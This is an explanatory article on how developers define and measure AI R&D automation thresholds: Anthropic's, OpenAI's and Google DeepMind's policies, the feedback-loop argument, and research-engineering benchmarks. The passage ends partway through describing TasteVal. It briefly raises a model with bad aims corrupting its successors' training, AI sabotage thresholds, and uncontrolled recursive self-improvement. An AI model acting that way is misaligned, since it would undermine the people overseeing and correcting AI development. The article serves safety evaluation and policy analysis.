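# Measuring whether an AI model can automate AI research

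## What is being measured, and why it is hard

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the research, engineering and experimentation that goes into making new AI models. AI models now do a good deal of this work. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true a year earlier. The leading developers' safety policies impose stricter requirements once a model can automate AI R&D or greatly speed it up. An automation threshold is the level of ability or effect at which those requirements begin.

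It is hard to tell whether a model has reached such a threshold, mainly because the thresholds concern a company's whole research effort. The tests one can run in an afternoon cover much smaller things, such as whether a model fixes a bug or makes a program run faster.

### What AI R&D consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and gathering the data), running them, and analysing the results.

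Suppose a researcher suspects that a model learns mathematics faster when its practice problems are ordered from easy to hard. To test this, she writes code that sorts the problems by difficulty and a second version that shuffles them, then trains a small model on each ordering. Training occupies computer chips for hours or weeks, and the total amount of calculation it uses is called the training compute. Halfway through, one run crashes, and she spends a day finding the fault. She then tests both models on the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. The easy-to-hard model scores 54% and the other scores 51%. The difference could be luck, so she repeats the runs with different random starting values, and the gap remains. Now she has to decide what to try next. She could test the idea on a model a hundred times larger, but that would tie up chips her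 colleagues want, and an effect found in small models may vanish in large ones, so it might be better to drop the idea.

Most of her hours went into research engineering (coding, training and debugging). Choosing the question and making the final decision took little time, but the value of everything else depended on them. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own work, divides the job the same way. It reports that Claude, the company's AI model, can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals. Two years earlier, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D* and found that they already thought engineering was easier to automate than generating ideas. Since then, AI agents have come into wider use. These are models that can run code, read the output and continue over many steps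 towards a goal without a person directing each one.

Four stages are too coarse to show which parts of the job a test covers, so the research organisation Epoch AI drew up a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI worries that forecasters extend whatever trend is easiest to plot. A trend in fine-tuning small models, for example, may not hold for coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective, and that future AI systems might make progress by routes that do not resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

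Counting the automated tasks is also not enough. An improvement has to pass through design, evaluation, testing at scale and bug-catching before it enters the training run of a company's main model, and according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole loop.

### Why developers single it out

People have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Since this feedback loop already exists, the concern behind the thresholds is how strong it might become.

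Chan, Winter and their co-authors, among them scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a feedback loop with two steps. AI systems that are good at AI R&D act as additional researchers, and they then produce better AI systems, which enlarge the research workforce again. Improvements in software matter most in the near term, because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

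Four frictions work against the loop. Easy discoveries run out, so each further step takes more labour. Experiments need compute, and training needs data. Some tasks may resist automation, and some processes, such as training runs of three months or more, take time however many researchers there are. The effect of the first friction depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which captures whether the research workforce grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of discovery. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* equals 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, from historical data on three subfields of AI, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if there were no other bottleneck.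 That condition matters a great deal. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and they have no direct evidence on processes that simply take time.

If the loop did start, years of advances would arrive in months, along with the problems they bring. People would have less time to test each model, fix its faults or decide not to develop a capability. They might also lose the ability to do these things. Researchers who no longer do the work would lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and a model with bad aims could corrupt the training of its successors.

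One reply is that an automated researcher can do safety research too, which OpenAI gives as one of its reasons for building one. But OpenAI also writes that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The metrics paper by Chan and colleagues suggests that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure. Even a large gain in safety research would not give legislatures or courts more time.

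### Five quantities

Between a model that passes a coding test and a loop of this kind lie several quantities that people easily run together.

1. Success on research tasks is how often a model completes set pieces of AI R&D work.
2. Substitution is a model's doing a researcher's whole job, including the parts that nobody would think to write down as a task.
3. Uplift is how many times faster or more productive a researcher is with AI than without it, or than with an earlier AI.
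4. Acceleration is the present rate of progress, meaning how fast model capabilities improve per unit of time, divided by a baseline rate.
5. Attribution is the division of an acceleration between AI and other causes, such as more compute or more hiring.

A high value for one of these does not determine the value of the next. Take an invented company where a typical project lasts ten working days: three of coding, two of choosing experiments and reading results, and five of waiting for training runs. A new model passes 19 of 20 tasks in a coding test and, in daily use, makes coding ten times as fast. Coding now takes 0.3 days instead of three, so the researcher's own work falls from 5 days to 2.3, an uplift of about 2.2. The project falls from 10 days to 7.3, so findings arrive about 1.37 times as fast, assuming that she does not start a second project while she waits. Suppose also that half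 of the company's progress comes from such findings and half from growth in training compute, and that the two contributions add. Then the company's models improve about 1.2 times as fast as before (0.5 × 1.37 + 0.5), and the new model has not replaced any employees.

If the company also doubles the rate at which it adds compute that year, the compute half of the sum rises from 0.5 to 1, and the measured acceleration is about 1.7. The new model accounts for 0.18 of the extra 0.68, a little over a quarter, but an observer who had only the curve of benchmark scores might well attribute the acceleration to the model.

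The arithmetic is a form of Amdahl's law from computer science, in which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. At Anthropic, for example, human code review became a bottleneck once models were writing so much of the code.

Low substitution does not imply a small speedup either. If coding took nine of the project's ten days, the same model would cut the project to 1.9 days, more than five times as fast, and still replace nobody. Anthropic similarly argues that even if Claude never acquires good judgement about what to study, each person can steer far more work than before, and progress could keep accelerating. A company that measured only substitution could miss this acceleration.

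Most of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected that a model able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate AI R&D. Models have since saturated well-known tests of this kind, which means they score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. People still disagree about how large the acceleration is. A rising score shows that automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is.

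The step from uplift to acceleration is no more certain. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress by speeding up its staff would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which would imply something like a fortyfold speed-up of researchers' labour. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guesses in its reply, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that about fivefold would be enough. The two may mean different things by productivity, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, with a disagreement this large, a perfectly accurate measurement of uplift would not show whether progress had doubled.

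Evaluators need to determine whether AI caused a speedup in AI research because a threshold may depend on it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads Anthropic's policy as requiring both a doubled pace of progress and a plausible case that AI is the cause. AI's share of the speedup can also change within months. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, but thought that other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025.

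### Showing that a threshold has been reached, and ruling it out

A developer can ask for evidence that a model has reached a threshold or for evidence that it has not, and lacking one kind of evidence does not amount to having the other. If a model completes a task, and the answer had not leaked into its training data, then it can do that task. But if it fails, the testers may have done too little elicitation, which is the work of drawing out a model's best performance through tools, prompts, computing budget and repeated tries. A weak result is therefore evidence against an ability only to the extent that the testers tried hard to get a strong one.

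A rule-out argument uses evidence to conclude that a model has not reached a threshold. It usually does this by showing that the model cannot do something that any model at the threshold could do. If the model passes the test, it may still be below the threshold, but the test no longer provides evidence of that. For example, replacing a researcher requires writing good code, but it also requires much more. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, and the company was left relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that the model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job.

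Two parties can read the same evidence and agree about a model's risk but not about whether it has crossed a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR did not demonstrate that they had crossed it, but could not rule it out.

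Each kind of error does harm. If a developer wrongly concludes that its model is below the threshold, it adds further safeguards late, or after the model has helped build the next one. Chan and colleagues stress that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so preparations that began only once the evidence was clear would come too late.

The opposite error, a false alarm, delays useful work and diverts scarce effort to protections that are not yet needed. It may also reduce safety, because, as Anthropic warns, a careful developer that slows down alone could let a less careful one take the lead. OpenAI has published a rare account of the effects of acting on unproven evidence. In August 2026, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary signs that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities. Over the following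 week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This case concerned hacking rather than AI R&D, and chip allocation does not measure how much was lost by delaying Astra. Still, most of the freed compute went to other research, which suggests that a false alarm of this sort does less harm than a full stop would.

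Where a policy puts the burden of proof determines which error it risks. A developer that adds safeguards only once someone has shown that a model has crossed the threshold will sometimes add them too late. If it adds them whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, it will sometimes add them unnecessarily, and more often as its tests saturate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

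Developers do much of the measuring because only they have the records of how their staff and models work. METR and Epoch AI measure from outside. Governments also contribute, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paid for Owen's interviews, according to its *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Outsiders sometimes get inside access, but with conditions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to non-public data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

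## What the thresholds say

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written an automation threshold, but they do not measure the same quantity. Anthropic has revised the wording of its threshold four times since adopting it in October 2024, partly because earlier versions were ambiguous.

### Anthropic's wording before July 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, published in September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The closest was one for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company demoted that threshold to a checkpoint in October 2024 because it no longer believed that such abilities, at the level it had first considered,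 required stronger safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for AI R&D, because advances in AI might outpace the company's ability to evaluate them, and because a model that could advance AI research might be an early sign of models that could automate research in other fields.

In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, which limits the comparison to work done through a computer. A model reached the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

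A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 quantified "dramatic". The effective compute of the world's most capable model would have to grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic roughly estimated average growth at 35x a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or about 1,000x.

From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a rule-out argument, an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This became difficult for AI R&D-4 with Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that the model was below that level, but conceded that being confident of this required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

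Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that level. It has a single threshold for automated research, and a model that could do one junior researcher's whole job does not meet it. Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. Anthropic also has a separate threshold for sabotage by AI systems, which depends on how heavily people rely on a system and what it has access to, whether or not it could replace anyone.

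Under version 3.0, a model met the research threshold if Anthropic judged that it could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. Some readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities (acceleration) or the productivity of researchers (uplift). A company may reach that level of uplift long before it reaches that level of acceleration. In April 2026 Anthropic answered that it meant the rate of progress in capabilities.

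Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled that ambiguity and also changed the baseline from the 2018–2024 rate of progress to the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". On its website, Anthropic described the update as a clearer definition that did not significantly change the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged that the new definition "involves some substantive changes". The change of baseline seems to be one of them. People can at least use records to argue about the 2018–2024 rate, but nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed this year without AI's help.

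Anthropic changed the baseline again in July. Version 3.1 compared progress with the rate expected without AI, and version 3.4 added a comparison with the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much. Suppose that capabilities had been improving by 10 points a year on some scale, and that the easy discoveries then ran out. Progress would have fallen to 5 points a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at 10. Under version 3.1 that is a doubling, because 10 is twice the expected 5. Under version 3.4 progress would have to reach 20. Anthropic reasoned that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the most likely future is more of the same steady progress, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems make better AI systems at a growing pace.

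A smaller edit also makes the threshold harder to meet. In April it was enough that the trend "could lead" to still greater acceleration, but since July this has to be likely. Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new AI R&D wording harder to parse but acceptable in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his commentary on Anthropic's August risk assessment. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

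### Version 3.4, clause by clause

Version 3.4, the latest, took effect on 8 July 2026. The threshold nominally covers automated research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI R&D because it expects current models to be strongest there, finds the field easier to assess, and thinks automated AI research could quickly lead to the dangers in the other fields.

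A company can meet the threshold by substitution or by acceleration. Substitution requires Anthropic's models to be capable of doing the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do the same work for $4 billion would count, but not at $10 billion. Anthropic could meet this condition without dismissing anyone, because the models only have to be capable of the work.

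This is a far higher bar than the old AI R&D-4. A junior researcher mostly carries out what others have planned, while an entire research staff also chooses the questions, divides up the compute and decides when to abandon a project. Anthropic does not specify how fast the models must work. Models would seem to qualify whether they took a year or a week to match the staff's output, though the consequences would be very different. It is also unclear whether the cost of the models includes the compute for their experiments, which may well cost more than running the models.

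For acceleration, all of the following have to hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in aggregate AI capabilities at twice the rate it would have expected without significant AI contributions to the research.
- That progress is also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has observed without such contributions, where "extended" means at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
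- If the trend continues, still greater acceleration seems likely.

Anthropic defines "double" the rate of progress as two years of progress at the baseline rate made in one year. In its example, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9x. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81x, so a doubled rate means 81x in one year. Doubling the 9x to get 18x is an easy mistake. Effective compute grows 18x in about 1.3 years at the baseline rate, so a year of 18x growth is only about 1.3 times as fast as normal.

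If effective compute normally grows by a factor *b* in a year but grows by a factor *g* this year, the acceleration is log *g* / log *b*. With *b* = 9 and *g* = 81, the acceleration is 2.

The example also shows why Anthropic distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling productivity. Suppose existing contracts fix the supply of chips, so compute still triples each year whatever the researchers do. Reaching 81x then takes a 27x gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Algorithmic progress therefore has to triple for overall progress to double. If twice as many ideas bring less than twice the algorithmic progress, researchers' productivity has to more than triple.

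The company could also reach 81x by buying enough chips to raise compute 27x in the year while its algorithms improved at the usual pace. The rate of progress would still double, but this would not meet the threshold, because AI would not be a substantial cause of the doubling.

The 9x baseline in the example is only an illustration. If the baseline were instead the 35x a year that Anthropic once estimated for 2018 to 2024, a year of 81x growth would be an acceleration of about 1.24, not a doubling. Whether a given year crosses the threshold can depend almost entirely on the baseline, and Anthropic has not quantified either of the two baselines in version 3.4. It would also have to decide when AI's contributions became "significant", because that date determines which past years can count as the fastest. Effective compute is only a proxy, since the threshold concerns "AI aggregate capabilities",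 which Anthropic does not define.

A past stretch of progress must have lasted at least three model generations to serve as the baseline, which prevents one lucky release from raising it. The doubling itself has no minimum duration. Anthropic does not say what counts as a generation, and developers now release several models a year, some of them only small improvements on the last.

The words "or expect" allow Anthropic to declare the threshold met on a forecast, before any doubling has taken place, and the company has done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged, with uncertainty,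 that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

The two statements do show an ambiguity in the policy, however. Elsewhere in version 3.4, Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold, and attaches duties to such models. But the threshold is a rate of progress, which describes a company or an industry over a period of time, so it is unclear which model has crossed it when the pace doubles.

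The acceleration conditions set different standards of proof. AI only has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, but further acceleration has to be likely. The low standard for causation helps a cautious evaluator, because the effects of AI, compute and hiring are hard to separate. An evaluator who was sure that progress had doubled, and fairly sure that AI was responsible, could still conclude that the threshold had not been met if she expected the pace to level off.

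The decision rests with Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out and interprets the policy. They approve the risk assessments and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that elects some of the company's directors. The same two people propose changes to the policy's wording, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. If a model crosses the threshold and Anthropic removes important information from the public version of its risk report, at least one outside organisation must review the full version. The reviewers publish their opinion, which is not binding.

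Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, to assess its models' alignment systematically, and to run ambitious security projects. It also recommends that any developer that crosses the threshold be able to make a strong case that even a leading state could not steal or misuse its models to catastrophic effect, but it does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. It commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, for instance if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

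### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is at the High level if its impact, compared with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024, is equivalent to giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant".

This threshold defines uplift by the help an imaginary colleague would give, but that colleague would speed up some researchers more than others. If an assistant took over all the coding and explaining the tasks took no time, a researcher who codes three days out of five would get through her work 2.5 times as fast, while someone who codes one day in five would work only 1.25 times as fast. OpenAI gives no figure for the average researcher and names no test or survey that would settle the question. An experiment could give some researchers a human engineer and others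 the model, but it would need a great many good mid-career engineers, who are expensive.

Researchers already used AI to write code in 2024, so the 2024 baseline is a researcher with weaker AI, and a measurement against no AI at all would overstate the uplift. People OpenAI has hired since then have no 2024 output at the company to compare with. Over time, fewer staff will be able to say from experience how fast they worked in 2024.

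A model reaches the Critical level if it is capable of recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. Either of two indicators is enough. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator because it should appear early. The framework does not specify whether "superhuman" means better than a typical scientist or better than the best, or whether the agent must excel at every part of the job, including choosing what to study.

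The lagging indicator is much more concrete. The model must cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the pace must hold for several months. OpenAI gives the example of four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 rate. This is a fivefold acceleration, compared with Anthropic's twofold threshold. If effective compute normally grows 9x a year, as in Anthropic's example, five years of normal progress in one year would multiply it by 9⁵, or about 59,000.

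A company whose progress had tripled because of AI could therefore be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's lagging indicator. Because the lagging indicator requires several months of faster progress, the evidence also arrives late. At five times the 2024 pace, a company would make fifteen months' worth of progress in three months. Under its framework, OpenAI is to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. If it relied only on the lagging indicator, it would halt after the burst of progress that the level is supposed to guard against. The leading indicator could give earlier warning, but it is also the most vaguely defined.

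OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group and under the oversight of a committee of the board.

### Google DeepMind's levels

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates acceleration from substitution, as Anthropic does, but gives each its own level. A model reaches the uplift level if people can use it, or have used it, to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rates. It reaches the autonomy level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. The September 2025 revision kept both levels but renamed them acceleration and automation.

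The February wording gives no number for "substantially" and no dates for the historical rates. An evaluator who found that AI had sped up progress by 30% could not tell from the text whether the level had been reached. "Any team" is also ambiguous, since it might mean at least one team or every team, and a model could replace a team that tunes data pipelines long before it could replace every team.

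Google DeepMind's cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's. Models that did the research staff's work at four times the price would satisfy Anthropic's condition, but four times the price is hardly the "comparable" cost that Google DeepMind requires.

### The case for loose terms

Anthropic has defended some vagueness. When it stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024, it argued that such tests might miss new risks or trigger requirements well before a model was dangerous. It also said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. In version 3.4, it adds that it cannot yet give specific details of the evaluations that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. But it admits that this vagueness has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

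Mowshowitz no longer takes these documents literally. He would expect Anthropic or another leading developer to change a threshold, or find some other way around it, if a model technically crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. He would also expect the company to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it was technically below it. He thinks the companies have mostly made good decisions about what to release, but he wants them to honour thresholds even when doing so seems pointless, because the original idea was to agree on the response in advance.

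His objection applies more strongly to the undefined terms. A company can get around a word like "substantially" or "superhuman" by reinterpreting it, whereas to get around a numerical threshold it has to amend the threshold, and outsiders can see the amendment, as they can in Anthropic's changelog. The table compares the wordings.

| Threshold | Quantity measured | Baseline | Cost condition | Duration | Causal condition | Who decides | Left undefined |
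|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4: substitution | Ability to replace all research scientists and engineers | Anthropic's own research staff | Within a factor of 5 | None | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Speed of the work; which costs count |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: acceleration | Rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, doubled | Expected rate without significant AI contributions, and fastest past rate over at least three model generations | None | No minimum for the doubling | Automation plausibly a substantial cause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Aggregate capabilities; model generation; "significant"; "substantially" |
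| OpenAI, April 2025: High | Uplift of researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | None | None | Impact must come from the model | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | What an assistant is worth; how to measure it |
| OpenAI, April 2025: Critical, leading indicator | Ability of a research-scientist agent | Human scientists, by implication | None | None | None | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | "Superhuman"; which parts of the job |
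| OpenAI, April 2025: Critical, lagging indicator | Time per generational improvement, cut to a fifth | Equivalent progress in 2024 | None | Several months | The model must cause the improvement | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | What counts as a generation; how to show the cause |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: uplift | Rate of AI progress | Historical rates | None | None | Acceleration must result from use of the model | Internal councils | "Substantially"; which years |
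| Google DeepMind, February 2025: autonomy | Ability to do the work of any team improving AI | Google's research teams | Approximately comparable, all-inclusive | None | None | Internal councils | "Any team"; how close "comparable" is |

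## Testing models on research-engineering tasks

None of the developers' thresholds specifies a test that a model has to pass, but developers still use tests to judge how close a model is to a threshold. Most of these tests cover research engineering, and they measure the first of the five quantities, success on research tasks.

The testers give a model some code and data, a computer with one or more AI chips, a written goal, and a limit on time or compute. The model works on the task as an agent and submits a solution. A scoring program then measures, for example, how fast the code runs or how accurate a trained model is, usually on data that the agent has not seen. Because some tasks are scored in seconds and others as percentages, the testers convert the results to a common scale before averaging them. They may also pay people to attempt the same tasks under the same limits, because a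 score is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person would get.

### RE-Bench and the time limit

METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, showed how much depends on those limits. It has seven environments, each a task packaged with its code, data, hardware and scoring program. In one, the participant speeds up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script does. In another, the participant gets a language model with scrambled internal word representations and has to restore its performance. The other five are:

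- writing a fast low-level program for a graphics chip, known as a kernel
- predicting the best settings for a large training run from small runs
- building a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations
- training a small model to answer questions
- writing a program that helps an older model solve coding problems

METR gives the solution supplied at the start a score of 0 and its own strong reference solution a score of 1. Everything else falls on the line through those two points:

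normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

On the speed tasks, the "result" is the logarithm of the running time, so every halving of the time earns the same number of points. Suppose the supplied script takes 400 seconds and the reference solution takes 200. A solution that takes 283 seconds scores 0.5, and one that takes 100 seconds scores 2. METR's 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, scoring above zero in 82% and matching or beating the reference solution in 24%.

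With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. Each total could cover several attempts, of which only the best counted, so the experts' 32-hour result was the best of four eight-hour attempts.

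The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person. In two hours they could try many ideas while an expert was still getting to know the code. One agent wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did. But the agents gained little from extra time, whereas people kept learning from their failed attempts. So whether the agents beat the experts depended on how many hours METR allowed. Since real research projects last for weeks, the 32-hour result was more relevant to an automation threshold.

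That result is now out of date. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts up to 40 hours of chip time per task on a newer set of AI research tasks, and the best model beat the best human attempts. Newer models also made better use of a long budget. Only 21% of runs by GPT-5, from 2025, improved their chosen solution after the thirtieth hour, compared with 43% of runs by Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026.

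### The suites developers cite

CORE-Bench, released by Princeton researchers in 2024, tests whether an agent can reproduce a published result using the paper's code. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the output. The best agent at the time scored about 21% at this level. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, declared that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved it. The model had scored 42% with the benchmark's original agent software and 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code. After Kapoor corrected grading errors by hand, the Claude Code score rose to 95%.

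PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is harder because the agent has to write the code itself. The agent gets 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference and tries to replicate each from scratch. Another model grades the work against thousands of small criteria, most of which the papers' authors approved. The best agent in the original study scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours.

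Grading is expensive enough to limit how often anyone can repeat a full evaluation, which costs about $832 according to *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026). The same work introduces an agent, AiScientist, which scored between 18% and 32% on two of the papers when it ran on Gemini 3 Flash (2025) or GLM-5 (2026). Those models were not the strongest available, so the scores are weak evidence of how well frontier models would do.

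MLE-bench, another OpenAI test, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The score is the share of competitions in which an agent would have won a medal against the human entrants. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026.

OpenAI has also made tests out of its own work. One used pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The model received the code from before an OpenAI engineer's change and a description of what was needed, and its version had to pass hidden tests. In another, OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA), models had to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5 solved about 2% of them in 2025.

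OpenAI replaced much of this suite in July 2026. Its coding test Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated, and a review had found that some OPQA problems could not be solved under the test conditions, which partly explained the low scores on OPQA. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the replacements, which OpenAI first used on GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time.

| Test | Task | Scoring | OpenAI's finding |
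|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days | Bugs resolved | Sol clearly better than GPT-5.5, but it solves only some of the hard ones |
| KernelGen 1P | Write kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed relative to a baseline | Strong performance |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a target score faster, using one chip | Share of the baseline training time removed | Substantial improvement over GPT-5.5 |
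| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small base model on a given benchmark within five hours | 0 for matching the base model, 1 for matching or beating a reference version tuned to follow instructions | Better than GPT-5.5, but often falls back on a few strategies |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Enter 72 machine-learning competitions, some from 2025 and 2026 | Percentile among strong AI-made solutions | More informative than the original, though nearer its ceiling |

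These scores can understate large improvements. In the NanoGPT test, the best human solution cuts training time by 72%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. Doubling that speed would raise the score only from 72% to 86%. On PostTrainBench Lite, a model that far exceeds the reference version scores the same as one that just matches it.

OpenAI concluded that no GPT-5.6 model reached its High level for self-improvement. It has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

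Anthropic's internal suites consist mostly of optimisation problems with a measurable result, such as speeding up kernels or the training of a small language model. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up on the training task. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 could do long software-engineering tasks to a high standard but was still far from fully automating research.

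That judgement did not follow from the scores, because the suites cover only part of AI research. Chan and colleagues observe in their paper on metrics that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and largely leave out generating and prioritising ideas.

### Testing the choice of experiments

An agent may do well on RE-Bench or MLE-bench because it chooses good experiments, or because it writes code so quickly that it has time for bad ones. TasteVal separates the two. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their test supplies the problem and measures the other two abilities.

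Two agents divide the work. The model under test is the Researcher, which describes experiments in words but cannot write or run experiment code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. The Coder is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Two other models check the messages between the Researcher and the Coder, one for each direction. Whoever plays the Researcher sees scores on a validation set, a sample of data for checking progress, but the final score comes from a separate test set. A run ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of elapsed time.

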